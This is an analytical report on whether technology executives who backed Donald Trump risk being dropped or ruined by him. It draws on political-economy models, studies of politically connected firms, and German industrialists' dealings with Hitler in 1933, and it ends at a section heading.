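# Whether tech executives' alliances with political leaders endanger the executives and their own supporters

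## The claim and the people it concerns

At Donald Trump's second inauguration, on 20 January 2025, the heads and founders of several of the world's largest technology companies sat directly behind his family. They were Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Sundar Pichai of Google, Tim Cook of Apple, Shou Zi Chew of TikTok, and Elon Musk of Tesla, SpaceX and the social network X. All six sat closer to the president than his Cabinet nominees, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech favored with better seats than Cabinet nominees at Trump inauguration* (2025), and they had donated heavily to his inaugural fund. Such seats usually go to relatives, former presidents and other honoured guests, as AP's *Donald Trump, a Populist President, Flanked by Tech Billionaires* (2025) noted.

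Much of the commentary that followed was about what this alliance might do to American democracy. Joe Biden had already warned in his farewell address that the country was becoming an oligarchy of tech billionaires. A smaller group of writers argued instead that the alliance is dangerous to the executives themselves and to their supporters. A business owner who helps a leader gain power may find that the leader no longer needs him, or the leader may fall and bring the owner down too.

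People often use the terms in this argument loosely, so this report defines them. A *backer* is a business owner or executive who gives a political leader money, media support, technology or service. His *followers* are the people who support him: employees, shareholders, customers, the founders of smaller companies, and libertarian voters who share his cause. An *oligarch* is a very rich person who uses wealth to gain political influence and political influence to protect wealth. The Moscow Times' *America's Oligarchs Could Be Even More Powerful Than Russia's*, an opinion piece from May 2025, sets a stricter test, under which a businessman becomes an oligarch only when he can bend national politics to his own interest. It is not obvious that everyone on the platform meets that test, because some of them may have been there under political pressure.

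### Two versions of the warning

The Russian-born writer Anastasia Edel gave the most familiar version of this warning in *Why America's Oligarchs May Regret Their Obedience*, published in The Atlantic in 2025. She argues that very rich men support a leader because they expect him to protect their property and give them the policies they want. For a time both sides benefit, the owners from tax breaks and deregulation and the leader from help in consolidating control. He then uses that control to weaken the courts, the legislature, the independent agencies and the press, which were the only institutions that could hold him to his side of the deal. Political economists call this a commitment problem, because a powerful person's promise may not bind him once he stops benefiting from it. With the restraints gone, Edel writes, the president "can pick them off one by one", and the owners he leaves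 alone learn to obey.

Her evidence is that Vladimir Putin, within a few years of his election in 2000, turned on several of the businessmen who had sponsored his rise. She acknowledges that America differs from Russia in having working elections, institutions that have lasted centuries, a varied civil society and a far larger and more diverse economy. But she sees resemblances in the use of loyalists in place of institutional checks, the attacks on lawyers who work for the president's opponents and the demolition of independent agencies. She also notes that Russia's prosecutor general, like the American attorney general, is a presidential nominee. All of this makes the Russian path imaginable, but it doesn't show how far along it the United States has gone. Her whole argument depends on that middle step, the weakening of the institutions.

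*The Disposable Oligarchs* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article by Christopher Hartwell of ZHAW, a Swiss university, and Tricia Olsen of the University of Minnesota, describes a system it calls "authoritarian state capitalism". In this system, the economy is nominally private, but the state constantly intervenes to benefit an elite that has not yet captured every institution. Hartwell and Olsen argue that a ruler in this position wants the sources of power he doesn't yet control. Economic power is the most important counterweight to political power, so powerful, independent owners become targets because of their independence, whether or not they supported his rise.

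The two scholars say the same thing has happened outside Russia. According to ZHAW's summary of the article, business elites in countries such as Turkey and Saudi Arabia have faced fines in the billions, forced sales, detentions and asset seizures. The scholars make a more limited case about the United States. They accept that its political system differs fundamentally from those of classic authoritarian regimes, but point to polarisation, growing executive power and legal tools aimed at political opponents as signs of backsliding. They see two ways out. Business leaders could actively reinforce democratic institutions, or a public backlash against concentrated power could push them to reconsider their position.

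Edel explains how a leader becomes able to attack his backers, and Hartwell and Olsen explain why he would want to. The two arguments are compatible, but they point to different victims. If ability is all that matters, any backer is at risk once the courts are weak. If the motive is to remove independent power, the owner with his own fortune, audience and customers should be in the most danger, and the one who owes everything to the leader should be fairly safe. The political scientist José Kaire suggests in *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (2026) that new sources of wealth let a ruler bring in allies whose success depends on him and use them to weaken the established elite. If he is right, one backer's rise can contribute to another's ruin. Kaire is writing mainly about Xi Jinping's China and its AI companies, and he says that nobody yet knows how far the process goes there.

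### Three dangers that people run together

Both warnings are mainly about a leader who turns on his backers, which is only one way such an alliance can go wrong.

A backer can also fall *with* his leader. If the leader loses an election, for example, his successor may cancel the backer's contracts and open the files. The backer is then in trouble even if the leader kept every promise he made. Hartwell discusses an example of a leader losing power, Hungary's break with its long-serving prime minister Viktor Orbán, in an interview for American Prestige's *The Oligarch-Authoritarian Bargain* (2026).

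The backer may also do well while his followers are harmed. Employees may lose jobs, small founders may lose out to larger rivals with better access, and libertarian voters who wanted a smaller state may get tariffs and government shareholdings. Shareholders who dislike the alliance can sell, but they can't do much to stop it, because many technology companies have two classes of shares, which make the founder's controlling stake hard to dilute. Atal, Taggart and colleagues (2025) observe in *Oligarchic sovereignty*, a scholarly forum on technology billionaires, that this lets founders pursue political aims at the expense of profit. Edel's essay also describes harm to someone else, though to a bystander rather than a follower. Her elderly aunt was injured by a car in a provincial Russian town and came under pressure to withdraw her testimony because the driver was a local official's son.

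What protects a political backer from one danger may expose him to another. Public, personal loyalty protects him fairly well from a leader's anger but very poorly if the leader is defeated, because people remember who stood beside the leader. The Princeton political theorist Jan-Werner Müller made a related point about the inauguration. Rich people have long bought influence in America, he argued, but these men were now doing it in full view, which could make them more vulnerable politically.

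### Why they sided with Trump

The executives who explained their choice at length talked about the Biden administration, not about strongmen. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz run Andreessen Horowitz, one of the best-known venture capital firms. On 5 July 2024 they published *The Little Tech Agenda*, a manifesto for technology startups, which they call "Little Tech" to set them apart from the giants. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) wrote that bad government policy had become the biggest threat to startups. They accused regulators of using investigations and threats to hobble the blockchain industry and of preparing to do the same to AI. They said agencies were pressing banks to cut off startups they disfavoured. They also complained that antitrust regulators were blocking large companies from buying small ones. Such sales are one of the main ways founders and their investors get paid.

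Eleven days later, in a podcast episode titled *Trump Vs. Biden*, the two men compared the candidates' technology policies and endorsed Trump. *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that the "final straw" for Andreessen was a tax proposal. Biden's Treasury wanted to tax unrealised capital gains, which are increases in the value of unsold assets, at 25 percent a year for people worth more than $100 million. Andreessen objected that founders would not have the cash to pay, because their wealth is mostly shares in a company that nobody is trading yet. If a funding round raises the paper value of a founder's stake by $40 million, a 25 percent tax comes to $10 million, and he has to sell part of the company to pay it. Andreessen argued that if this happened every few years, nobody sensible would start a company instead of taking a salary at Google.

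On AI, they objected to Biden's 2023 executive order, which they thought would hand the field to a cartel of large firms. Andreessen also said White House officials had told them the government could classify whole areas of mathematics, as it had once done with nuclear physics. On crypto, they accused the Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator, of going outside the law to crush the industry through case-by-case enforcement.

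The two men's case was self-interested, and they hardly hid it; Horowitz said the future of their business was at stake. Hetzner noted that they left out the fraud at the crypto exchange FTX, which had done a lot to prompt regulators to act against the industry, and the part that venture capitalists played in the run on Silicon Valley Bank. A critic at Tech Policy Press answered that the Federal Trade Commission's AI cases concerned companies that had misled people, and that the agenda amounted to a defence of the firm's portfolio. Still, the complaints were specific and a second Trump term could plausibly fix most of them, so a crypto investor's vote can be explained without a theory of oligarchy.

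Two details in the manifesto look different in hindsight. It attributes American technology leadership partly to the rule of law, which Hartwell and Olsen think such alliances erode. It also condemns big incumbents for using their influence in Washington to shut out small companies, but six months later leaders of incumbent companies sat behind the president's family.

### Believers and hedgers

"The tech executives" were more than one group. The *tech right* is the set of investors, founders and writers in American technology who moved towards Trump's coalition around 2024. In July 2024, the investor David Sacks, later Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, posted a list of 17 supporters, which Fortune (2024) reprinted. The list includes Andreessen and Horowitz, Peter Thiel, who co-founded the data company Palantir, and Palmer Luckey, who co-founded the weapons maker Anduril. Musk is the only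 one of the six executives at the inauguration who is on it.

The other five arrived later and for other reasons. *Tech oligarchs in the US*, a June 2026 commentary from OSW, a research institute in Warsaw, explains the difference well. Thiel and Musk wanted to change the state and saw Trump as the man to disrupt it. Bezos had to protect Amazon and his space company, Blue Origin, which depends heavily on NASA. Zuckerberg's company had suspended Trump's accounts after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, and Trump had campaigned on retribution and at one point threatened to send Zuckerberg to prison for life (Fortune, 2025). Cook needed relief from tariffs at a time when China made up to 90 percent of iPhones, and he got it within days of the April 2025 tariff announcement.

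Most large firms hedge this way to some extent under most governments. According to the Journal of Democracy article *Can Capitalism Save Democracy?*, companies that rely on political connections to protect their property seldom oppose whoever is in office.

The distinction complicates the Russian comparison. Edel's oligarchs sponsored Putin's rise, which describes Musk or Sacks reasonably well but not Zuckerberg, who came to terms with the power that now threatens him only after it had won. The alliance endangers a hedger only if he would have been safer keeping his distance, and that is far from clear for a man already under threat of prison. The warning can still apply to hedgers as a group, since each may be acting sensibly while together they remove the resistance that would have protected them all. Edel's phrase about picking them off one by one makes the most sense as a description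 of this collective effect.

### Rival readings

OSW sees an alliance in which both sides need each other, rather than one that endangers the backers. Trump gets friendlier media, investment announcements such as Apple's $600 billion pledge, and campaign money, including at least $238 million from the crypto sector by one count. His government gets technology that its armed forces and deportation programme rely on. The companies get exemptions and permissions, such as renewed approval for Nvidia to sell its H20 chips in China.

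If the government and technology companies depend on each other, there should be disputes in which the president backs down because the government can't do without a company's product. Favours on their own are weak evidence, because whoever grants an exemption can withdraw it, and the administration that let Nvidia sell the H20 had earlier blocked it from doing so. Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler, in their essay for the forum by Atal and colleagues, tend toward the opposite view from OSW and describe technology firms as subject to the demands of national strategy. They note that Apple moved part of its supply chain from China to India and Vietnam, and that the administration reprimanded it for not moving to the United States.

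The Moscow Times piece argues that American oligarchs are in a much stronger position than Russia's were. Russian fortunes came from rigged privatisations, so most Russians thought them illegitimate and Putin could threaten their owners at little political risk. American fortunes came from companies that people admire, in an economy too varied for ten business groups to own 60 percent of the stock market, as they did in Russia in 2003. American oligarchs also control new media, where they can make their case to the public. The author worries that these strengths make them more dangerous to democracy. The argument would be supported if a court ruled for a backer against the government, the government complied, and the public took the backer's side. The case for public support now looks weaker. In 2025 the piece relied on majorities who thought technology companies good for society, but a year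 later OSW reported that polls consistently showed declining trust in them and that a populist wing of Trump's own movement had turned against them.

A backer would also have a stronger bargaining position if he could *exit*, meaning move himself, his money or his business beyond a government's reach. Technology founders often talk about exit, and some have put money into private cities and "network states" that would govern themselves. But Musk's company town, Starbase, is in Texas, and even if a town there appointed its own environmental regulators, it would still be under federal law. Maha Rafi Atal, who introduces the forum, doubts that these founders aim to escape, since they keep using the state to get what they want.

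The bluntest alternative is that the alliance makes its members richer and more powerful. *Trump Is Creating a Monster Class That Will Dictate Our Fate* (Rothkopf, 2026), a furious opinion column from December, argues that favoured billionaires need only pledge personal loyalty, and cites the administration's approval of Musk's plans for brain implants and a million satellites. The donors also show little sign of regret. *There's One Group That Still Loves Trump* (Shephard, 2026) reports that young and Latino voters had turned against Trump by the autumn, but billionaires had not.

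All of that may be true without counting against Edel or Hartwell and Olsen, who expect the early years to be profitable. Good years fit both views, so a better test is what happens when a backer says no to the president. If he keeps his company and his contracts, the warning looks overstated. If he loses them while obedient rivals prosper, the warning is correct about the leader's power, but Rothkopf is right about the terms of the alliance, and the danger lies more in disobedience than in the alliance itself. No run of good years could refute a prediction that backers "may" come to regret their choice at some unstated date. To make that prediction meaningful, one would need to know how often leaders who could turn on their wealthy backers have done so.

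## Why a leader may drop wealthy backers, and how often it happens

Lending money to a king used to be a bad bet, because nobody could make him repay it. The English Crown solved this problem only after Parliament gained more control over royal finances in the late seventeenth century. Lenders then expected to be repaid, so the government could borrow far more at much lower interest. Niskanen Center's *The Paradox of Power*, which draws on work by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, points out that the Crown became better at winning wars with France because it had accepted limits on its power.

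A political backer provides money, an endorsement or the use of his platform before the election, and receives what he was promised afterwards, if at all. He can't enforce the deal, because no court will hear a donor's complaint that the president never delivered the deregulation he promised. This is a commitment problem, and it hurts the leader too, since backers who expect him to break his promises have no reason to help him.

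### Who can punish the leader

In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), the economist Roger Myerson works out when such a promise is credible. He imagines an island whose ruler collects a steady income. Challengers appear at random, and the ruler can defeat each one only with the help of "captains", who make a personal sacrifice to fight for him. Between battles he can govern without them. The battles can represent anything from the Battle of Hastings to a presidential election, and a captain can be someone who delivers votes.

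Myerson's example shows how large the ruler's temptation to cheat is. The ruler collects 90 a year, a challenger comes every five years on average, and everyone discounts the future at 5 percent. Fighting costs a captain 5. If both sides have 30 captains, each side has an even chance of winning. A captain then needs an income of 2.5 a year to be willing to fight. At that income, victory is worth 10 to him, so an even chance of it is worth 5, which just covers his cost. Paying 30 captains takes 75 of the ruler's 90, so he keeps 15.

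If the ruler keeps paying his captains, his 15 a year is worth 100 to him in total, allowing for the risk of losing a later battle. If he stops paying everyone, he keeps all 90 a year until the next challenger beats him, which is worth 360, so he will cheat. The captains can work this out before the first battle, so they stay at home. He has reason to keep his word only if they can remove him as soon as he cheats, because cheating is then worth nothing and keeping his word is worth 100.

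Myerson calls a body of supporters who can do this a "strong court", in the sense of a ruler's courtiers. He compares it with a "weak court", whose members can only desert the ruler at the next battle, and with an absolute ruler, who deals with each captain separately.

| Type of leader | What happens if he cheats one captain | Largest rival force against which he can recruit anyone |
|---|---|---|
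| Absolute | That captain deserts him | About 12 |
| With a weak court | All the captains desert him at the next battle | About 16 |
| With a strong court | The captains remove him at once | About 38 |

Competition in this example pushes every contender towards a force of 30, so a leader can recruit supporters and become strong only if he has a court strong enough to remove him.

Backers who help to weaken legislatures and courts are dismantling places where others could see a broken promise and punish the leader for it. But Myerson's result complicates Edel's warning, because the forum that protects supporters need not be a formal institution. An inner circle would be enough if it meets regularly, talks freely and can bring the leader down. Backers are exposed when the formal checks have gone and they have no such circle.

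The American technology executives don't seem to have such a court. Cook got tariff relief and Nvidia got export permission in separate dealings with the administration, which is close to Myerson's picture of an absolute ruler. The executives can read in the newspapers how the others are doing, so they might manage a weak court. Congress can remove a president, which makes it the nearest thing they have to a strong court, and a backer who helps make it obedient gives that up. Rivalry among backers makes this worse. Stanislav Markus, who studies property rights in Russia and Ukraine, argues that Russian oligarchs lack leverage over Putin because they compete with one another for favours, which keeps them from confronting the Kremlin together.

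In Myerson's model, a weak court can support only a small force when challenges are rare, because the leader seldom needs his supporters. The Constitution bars Trump from being elected again, so he has no more presidential campaigns of his own to fund, although he still needs votes in Congress and may care who succeeds him. Myerson also notes that a leader can cheat people his other supporters see as outsiders without losing anyone else's trust. If the populist wing of Trump's movement sees technology billionaires that way, it won't desert him for breaking a promise to one of them.

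In Myerson's model, clear-sighted backers would demand protection before supporting a leader. Stalin and Ivan the Terrible seem to be serious counterexamples, since both abused their own courtiers and stayed in power. Myerson answers that they are exceptions, and that their early supporters must have misjudged them, since nobody would knowingly help such a man to power. He may be right, but Edel accuses American executives of the same kind of misjudgment, and the model doesn't establish whether real backers are clear-sighted.

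Some evidence suggests that formal protection helps. In *Dictators as Founding Fathers*, the political scientists Albertus and Menaldo (2012) studied constitutions that Latin American autocracies adopted between 1950 and 2002. Ruling coalitions that adopted a constitution and operated under it lasted longer, which Albertus and Menaldo attribute to the security it gave the group that had launched the regime. But Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain a dictator only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, and therefore the means to challenge him. Ceremonial honors, such as a good seat at an inauguration, would not give executives that access.

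### Three parties who cannot trust each other

Myerson's captains are interchangeable, but real backers differ greatly in strength. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2008) asked which groups hold together when members have unequal power and can't make binding promises. In their model, any members who together hold more than half of the group's power can expel the rest, who then lose everything. The survivors can then do the same to each other. Everyone's first aim is to stay in the group, and their second is to share power with as few others as possible.

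Suppose one firm has power 3, another has 4, and a leader has 5. The total is 12, so it takes more than 6 to expel anyone. None of them can reach that alone, but any two can combine to expel the third.

The leader could propose to the larger firm that they expel the smaller one, and they would win by 9 to 3. But the leader's 5 would then be more than half of the remaining 9, so he could expel the larger firm too. The larger firm foresees this and refuses. The smaller firm refuses the same offer, because 5 is also more than half of 8. The two firms could combine against the leader and win by 7 to 5, but the larger firm's 4 would then be more than half of 7, and it would expel the smaller firm. The weaker member of any pair would be expelled next, so it never agrees, and all three survive even though none of them trusts the others.

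If the firms then give the leader money, data and favourable coverage, and his power rises from 5 to 8 while theirs stays at a combined 7, he holds more than half of the total of 15. He can then expel both firms without anyone's agreement, even if they unite against him.

This example shows how suddenly the danger can arrive. With a power of 6, or even 7, the leader still could not have dropped the firms, and they would have noticed no change in how he treated them, so each favour would have looked harmless. A backer should judge his safety by whether everyone else combined could still stop the leader, rather than by how well the leader has treated him so far.

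Small changes in the numbers can reverse the result. If both firms have a power of 4 and the leader has 5, the firms hold 8 of 13, and neither could later expel the other. They can therefore safely combine to expel the leader. If a giant company with a power of 10 is instead added to the original three, nobody dares to join it, because it would dominate any group it was in. The other three hold 12 of the 22 and already know that they are stable together, so they expel the giant, even though it is the strongest party. This is close to Hartwell and Olsen's point that independent strength can make an owner a target.

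Several of the assumptions fit the United States badly. Power is not a single number that everyone can see, and a president's authority to impose a tariff differs in kind from a company's ability to launch satellites. Expulsion is also rarely total, because an American owner who loses the president's favour normally keeps his shares, can sue, and can give money to the other party. Elections also redistribute power on a schedule that no coalition controls.

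The most important assumption for technology companies is that a leader loses nothing by expelling someone. That is why a leader with a power of 8 expels both firms. If one of them makes something he needs and can't get elsewhere, he has a reason to keep that firm, however strong he becomes.

### The price of a replaceable supporter

That reason is central to *selectorate theory*, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The *selectorate* is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition* is the part of it whose support he needs to stay in office. In a democracy the winning coalition is a large share of the voters, and in a military regime it may be a few generals.

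A leader has to give the members of his coalition just enough to stop them defecting to a rival. That amount depends on what they could expect from the rival, which depends in turn on how easily he could replace them. A challenger may promise a defector a great deal, but once in power he can choose his permanent coalition from the whole selectorate. If he needs 10 people and can pick from 20, the defector has about an even chance of being kept, but if he can pick from 1,000, the chance is one in a hundred.

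In a simplified two-year version, a rival offers supporters 10 in the first year, and in the second year pays those he keeps whatever the present leader is paying now. A supporter with an even chance of being kept by the rival will stay loyal to the present leader for about 6.7 a year. If that chance is one in a hundred, he will stay for about 5. When more people could do a supporter's job, the rival is less likely to keep him, so the present leader can pay him less.

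The theory also suggests that a challenger's backers run a special risk. A challenger needs whatever help he can get, but after he wins he finds out who is useful and reliable and can drop the rest. Technology investors who endorsed Trump in 2024 were in that position, although he had been president before, so they had more information than most such backers do.

Some technology backers are much easier to replace than others. There are many venture capitalists and crypto donors who can stand in for one another, but very few companies can put a large satellite into orbit. Selectorate theory therefore predicts that a donor who offers only money will need little reward and be easy to drop, while a supplier of something scarce can bargain. Hartwell and Olsen would reply that the leader also most wants to control the scarce supplier. Both could be right if the leader keeps the company running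 and looks for a way to get rid of its owner. AI might eventually do some of the work for which leaders now need supporters, which would leave nearly every supporter with less bargaining power.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* extends the theory to leaders who also fear a revolution. Such a leader can placate people with better public services, or restrict the things that help them organise, such as free assembly, transparency and a free press. Backers may not mind the restrictions at the time, but they need those same things to find out how the leader is treating other backers. Without that information, even Myerson's weak court stops working.

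### What happened to owners

All three models describe leaders' incentives. Researchers have studied share prices, property seizures and the fortunes of individual tycoons to find out how often leaders act on those incentives, and the results don't all agree.

Raymond Fisman's *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001), the best-known study of the subject, examined Indonesia under Suharto, who ruled for three decades. A Jakarta consultancy had rated business groups from 1 to 5 by how much they depended on him. Fisman compared how far the shares of 79 listed firms fell during six episodes between 1995 and 1997 when rumours spread that Suharto was ill. The closer a firm was to Suharto, the more its shares fell, and the gap was wider when the news was worse. Fisman estimated that perhaps a quarter of a well-connected firm's value came from the connection.

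The alliance was extremely profitable, but much of the gain depended on the health of the elderly Suharto. Although his friends had little reason to fear that he would turn on them, they could still fall with him, and investors marked their companies down whenever he went for a check-up. Share prices reflect what investors expect, not what eventually happened to the owners. Thomas Ferguson and Hans-Joachim Voth used share prices in a similar way to study German firms with ties to the Nazis.

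For Trump, the closest equivalent evidence concerns his first victory. *Surprise Election for Trump Connections* (Travers Child and colleagues, 2021) compared companies with and without ties to him. Connected companies' shares gained more around the unexpected 2016 result, and those companies later won more government contracts and faced fewer unfavourable regulatory actions. This is good evidence that a tie to Trump was valuable when he took office, but it doesn't show what the tie is worth when he leaves or when a backer quarrels with him.

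Studies of expropriation appear at first to support the warning. *If You're Against Them You're With Us* (Albertus and Menaldo 2012) examined seizures of land, banks and natural resources in Latin America between 1950 and 2002, and found that autocrats who expropriated on a large scale tended to stay in power longer. This suggests that the risk of losing power gave these autocrats little reason to leave owners' property alone.

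But most of the victims were not the dictator's backers. Albertus and Menaldo distinguish the "launching organisation", the group that put him in power, from the rich elite that was there before. The launching organisation can't tell whether a new dictator will stay loyal or secretly do a deal with the old elite. Promises won't convince it, so he proves his loyalty by seizing the old elite's property, which leaves him with nobody else to turn to. In their formal appendix, *A Signaling Model of Autocratic Expropriation*, the signal works only when a loyal dictator gains enough from expropriation to go through with it. Otherwise, loyal and disloyal dictators behave alike and the launching organisation learns nothing.

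Albertus later studied Peru, where military rulers carried out some 15,000 land expropriations between 1968 and 1980. In *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy* (2015), he argues that taking from a powerful old elite showed loyalty to the regime's supporters and provided resources to calm discontent from below. So a leader who ruins rich people may be doing it to show loyalty to his own backers.

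Among American technology executives, Sacks and Musk have some claim to belong to the launching group. Zuckerberg and Bezos look much more like the old elite that made peace with the winner, and large donations and seats on the inauguration platform don't necessarily change that. Taking something from them might please voters who had supported Trump from the beginning.

Foreign investors' experiences are better documented than those of domestic investors, and two studies of them help distinguish the risk that a leader will turn on his backers from the risk that he will leave office. *Democracy, Autocracy, and Expropriation of Foreign Direct Investment* covers actual seizures in 63 developing countries from 1960 to 1990. Autocrats were least likely to seize foreign assets when they faced strong political constraints and had been in office a long time. Democracies were most likely to do so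 when their leaders faced few constraints and changed often. Elections therefore did not guarantee investors' safety where other checks were weak.

A working paper, *Personalist Property* (2023), found that autocrats who ruled personally, with few constraints, were no more likely than others to expropriate foreign investors while in office. The study also examined changes of leader that followed fatal illnesses and accidents, which investors' behaviour could hardly have caused. The risk of expropriation rose at these moments, but only where the departing leader had ruled personally. Foreign companies, unlike domestic backers, have a home government to complain to, so the result can't be applied directly to domestic backers. Still, it suggests that an owner who has a good arrangement with a strongman should worry at least as much about the successor as about the strongman.

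The closest look at individual tycoons comes from Ukraine. In *Oligarchs, State, and Wealth Defense in Unconsolidated Democracies*, Markus and Charnysh used a large dataset of Ukrainian tycoons to test which political strategies were associated with keeping their fortunes through shocks. Supporting political parties and owning media helped, while holding public office and having easily moved assets did not. They suggest that parties and media helped because they gave owners flexibility. An owner who works through a party or a television channel can change sides and deny past loyalties.

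Standing behind a president's family on live television is nearly the opposite of that flexibility. Owning a social network fits the Ukrainian strategy, but taking a government job or having a very public friendship with a leader doesn't. However, Ukraine's presidents did lose elections. Flexibility is most useful where the other side may form the next government, and it might look like disloyalty under a leader who never leaves office.

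Ukrainian oligarchs dealt with the commitment problem another way, by promoting people with personal ties to them as members of parliament. *Oligarchic Networks of Influence and Legislatures in Developing Democracies* (Nitsova, 2025) shows this using network data and interviews from 2014 to 2022. A sponsored politician may break his promises, so an oligarch prefers to have an old associate in the seat. This protects the oligarch only as long as parliament has some power, so even a self-interested oligarch has a reason not to let a president take that power away.

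### Counting the backers who did not fall

None of these studies measures how often leaders turn on the businessmen who helped them, and no such figure seems to exist. The nearest figure is for government officials. *Reshuffles or Dismissals* (Baturo and Olar, 2026) covers autocratic cabinets from 1967 to 2020 and puts the median dismissal rate at about one in seven top officials a year. If every official ran that risk every year, nearly half of a cabinet would be dismissed within four years. Rulers moved a similar number of officials each year to other posts of similar rank.

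Losing a job in this way is common and usually undramatic. Of the eight men who ran Belarus's security police under Alexander Lukashenko between 1994 and 2020, one retired and seven moved to ministries, embassies, state companies or the Security Council. Baturo and Olar find that rulers who often dismiss officials are more likely to lose power, while those who reshuffle them are safer, because officials who expect to keep a post have less reason to plot. Their data are observational, so they don't claim to have proved cause and effect.

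A ruler can send a police chief to an embassy, but he can't so easily reassign a company's founder, whose position comes from his shares. He therefore has fewer gentle ways to end the relationship. But an owner can lose all his influence and remain very rich, which a sacked minister usually can't. The rate for officials suggests that favour doesn't last, but it doesn't measure a billionaire's risk of ruin.

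Baturo and Olar also complain that researchers have concentrated on dramatic events and overlooked ordinary ones. The same selection problem affects almost everything written about oligarchs. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the Russian oil magnate who went to prison under Putin, is much better known than businessmen who supported a strongman, received public contracts for twenty years and left their companies to their children.

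Wealthy backers will seem to lose their companies more often than they do if writers cover those losses more than the successes. Suppose 100 owners back leaders who come to power, and 10 of them later lose their companies. If journalists and historians write about all 10, but about only 10 of the 90 who did well, someone who read all of it would conclude that half of such backers lose their companies, when the true figure is one in ten.

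The bias can also run the other way, so that some fallen backers go uncounted. An owner who is pressured into selling to the leader's friend at a low price has good reason to say publicly that he sold for family reasons. Stock-market studies also miss him if his company was private. Even a complete list of fallen backers would not show what happened to similar owners who stayed uninvolved, which someone deciding whether to fund a leader needs to know. If leaders ruined one in ten of their backers and one in five of the owners who refused to help, backing the leader would have been the safer choice.

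## German industrialists under Hitler

In Nazi Germany, some industrialists helped Adolf Hitler and others kept their distance, and historians know a good deal about what happened to both groups. The industrialists' best-documented meeting with Hitler took place in Berlin on 20 February 1933, three weeks after he became chancellor. His cabinet included only two other Nazis, and his party, which had lost votes at the last election, needed money for a new one on 5 March.

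Hermann Göring, one of those two ministers, invited the country's leading industrialists to his official residence. In a telegram that later became an exhibit before the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, he told the steel and arms maker Gustav Krupp that Hitler would explain his policies. About 25 men came, including Krupp, the steel magnate Friedrich Flick, Albert Vögler of the steel company Vereinigte Stahlwerke, and Georg von Schnitzler of the chemical company IG Farben. Hjalmar Schacht, a former head of the central bank, acted as host.

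According to a report of the speeches from Krupp's private files, published by the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Hitler told the industrialists that "private enterprise cannot be maintained in the age of democracy". He said he needed complete power to crush the other side, and that one should strike only once one's power could rise no further. He was talking about the Communists, but backers should also worry about a leader who says he will wait to strike until he needs nobody's consent.

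Krupp thanked Hitler on behalf of the guests. In a memorandum written two days later, also a Nuernberg Military Tribunal exhibit, Krupp noted that he had advised against a detailed discussion and had agreed that business could flourish only in a strong and independent state. After Hitler left, Göring asked for money. He said the sacrifice would be easier if industry realised that this election would surely be the last for ten years, and probably for a hundred. Edel warns about a leader who weakens the institutions that could hold him to a bargain. Göring announced in advance that such institutions would be removed, and gave this as a reason to donate.

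Schacht then proposed a fund of 3 million Reichsmarks, according to a statement by von Schnitzler that prosecutors read to the International Military Tribunal (1945). Companies and trade associations paid in about 2.1 million between 23 February and 13 March, roughly a sixth of it after the election. IG Farben gave 400,000, but in the affidavit reprinted as *Georg von Schnitzler on Hitler's Appeal to Leading German Industrialists*, von Schnitzler (1945) said that he never heard of the matter again and knew of no evidence that his company had paid.

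### Late backers and a fast return

In *German Big Business and the Rise of Hitler* (1985), the historian Henry Ashby Turner disputed the view that big business bought Hitler his dictatorship. He argued that large corporations had rarely given to the Nazis before 1933, that the party mostly financed itself, and that businessmen who gave it money were often hedging by giving to several right-wing parties. Turner accepted that the February 1933 meeting produced the first important contribution from organised big business, but Hitler was already chancellor by then.

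Only a few major industrialists, such as Emil Kirdorf and Fritz Thyssen, had openly supported Hitler before he took office, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Hitler's Speech to the Industry Club in Düsseldorf*. In testimony held by Harvard's Nuremberg Trials Project, Flick said he had given a million marks to Paul von Hindenburg's presidential campaign against Hitler in 1932. Flick had an interest in saying so after the war, but the donation, if he made it, was more than twice what IG Farben gave the Nazis a year later. A group of businessmen and landowners did petition Hindenburg in November 1932 to make Hitler chancellor, but Hindenburg appointed a general instead.

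Ferguson and Voth, in *Betting on Hitler* (2008), accepted that Turner's view had become the consensus but found many more ties than it suggested. They listed businessmen who had given money to the party, Hitler or Göring, signed the petition, or joined or financed groups that advised the Nazis on economic policy. They counted a company as connected if at least one of these men sat on its executive board or its supervisory board, which in Germany hires and fires the executives. Of 751 companies listed in Berlin, 115 were connected, and these made up more than half of the sample's market value.

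Between 10 January and 10 March 1933, the connected companies' shares rose by about 7 percent on average, while the rest hardly moved. After allowing for differences such as size and dividends, Ferguson and Voth put the advantage at 5 to 8 percent. It barely changed when they controlled for the army's own list of likely suppliers, which suggests that investors were not simply buying companies that would profit from rearmament. The advantage was still 6.5 percent when they left out companies whose only tie was the meeting at Göring's residence.

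A company counted as "connected" if even one member of its supervisory board supported the Nazis, so the figures don't show that half of German big business was Nazi. They also don't contradict Turner, whose main question was whether business money brought Hitler to power. Many large companies could have had a Nazi supporter on the board without having done much to help the party take office.

Shares in firms tied to Hitler beat the others by about 2 percent in the month he took office, when his government still looked as if it might not last. The gap was about 4.5 percent the next month, when the government suspended civil liberties after the Reichstag fire, arrested Communists and won its election. Investors therefore valued a tie to Hitler most as the restraints on him were disappearing. That made sense if they were thinking about contracts, because a dictator who lasts can hand out favours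 for longer. Ferguson and Voth apply the average gain for connected firms to IG Farben and attribute 86 million Reichsmarks of its rise in value to the connection, more than 200 times its donation.

The share price data end in May 1933 and don't show how many of the connections eventually proved valuable. An investor who bought in March 1933 couldn't have known what Hitler would demand from these companies four years later.

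### Thyssen, Junkers and the Jewish owners

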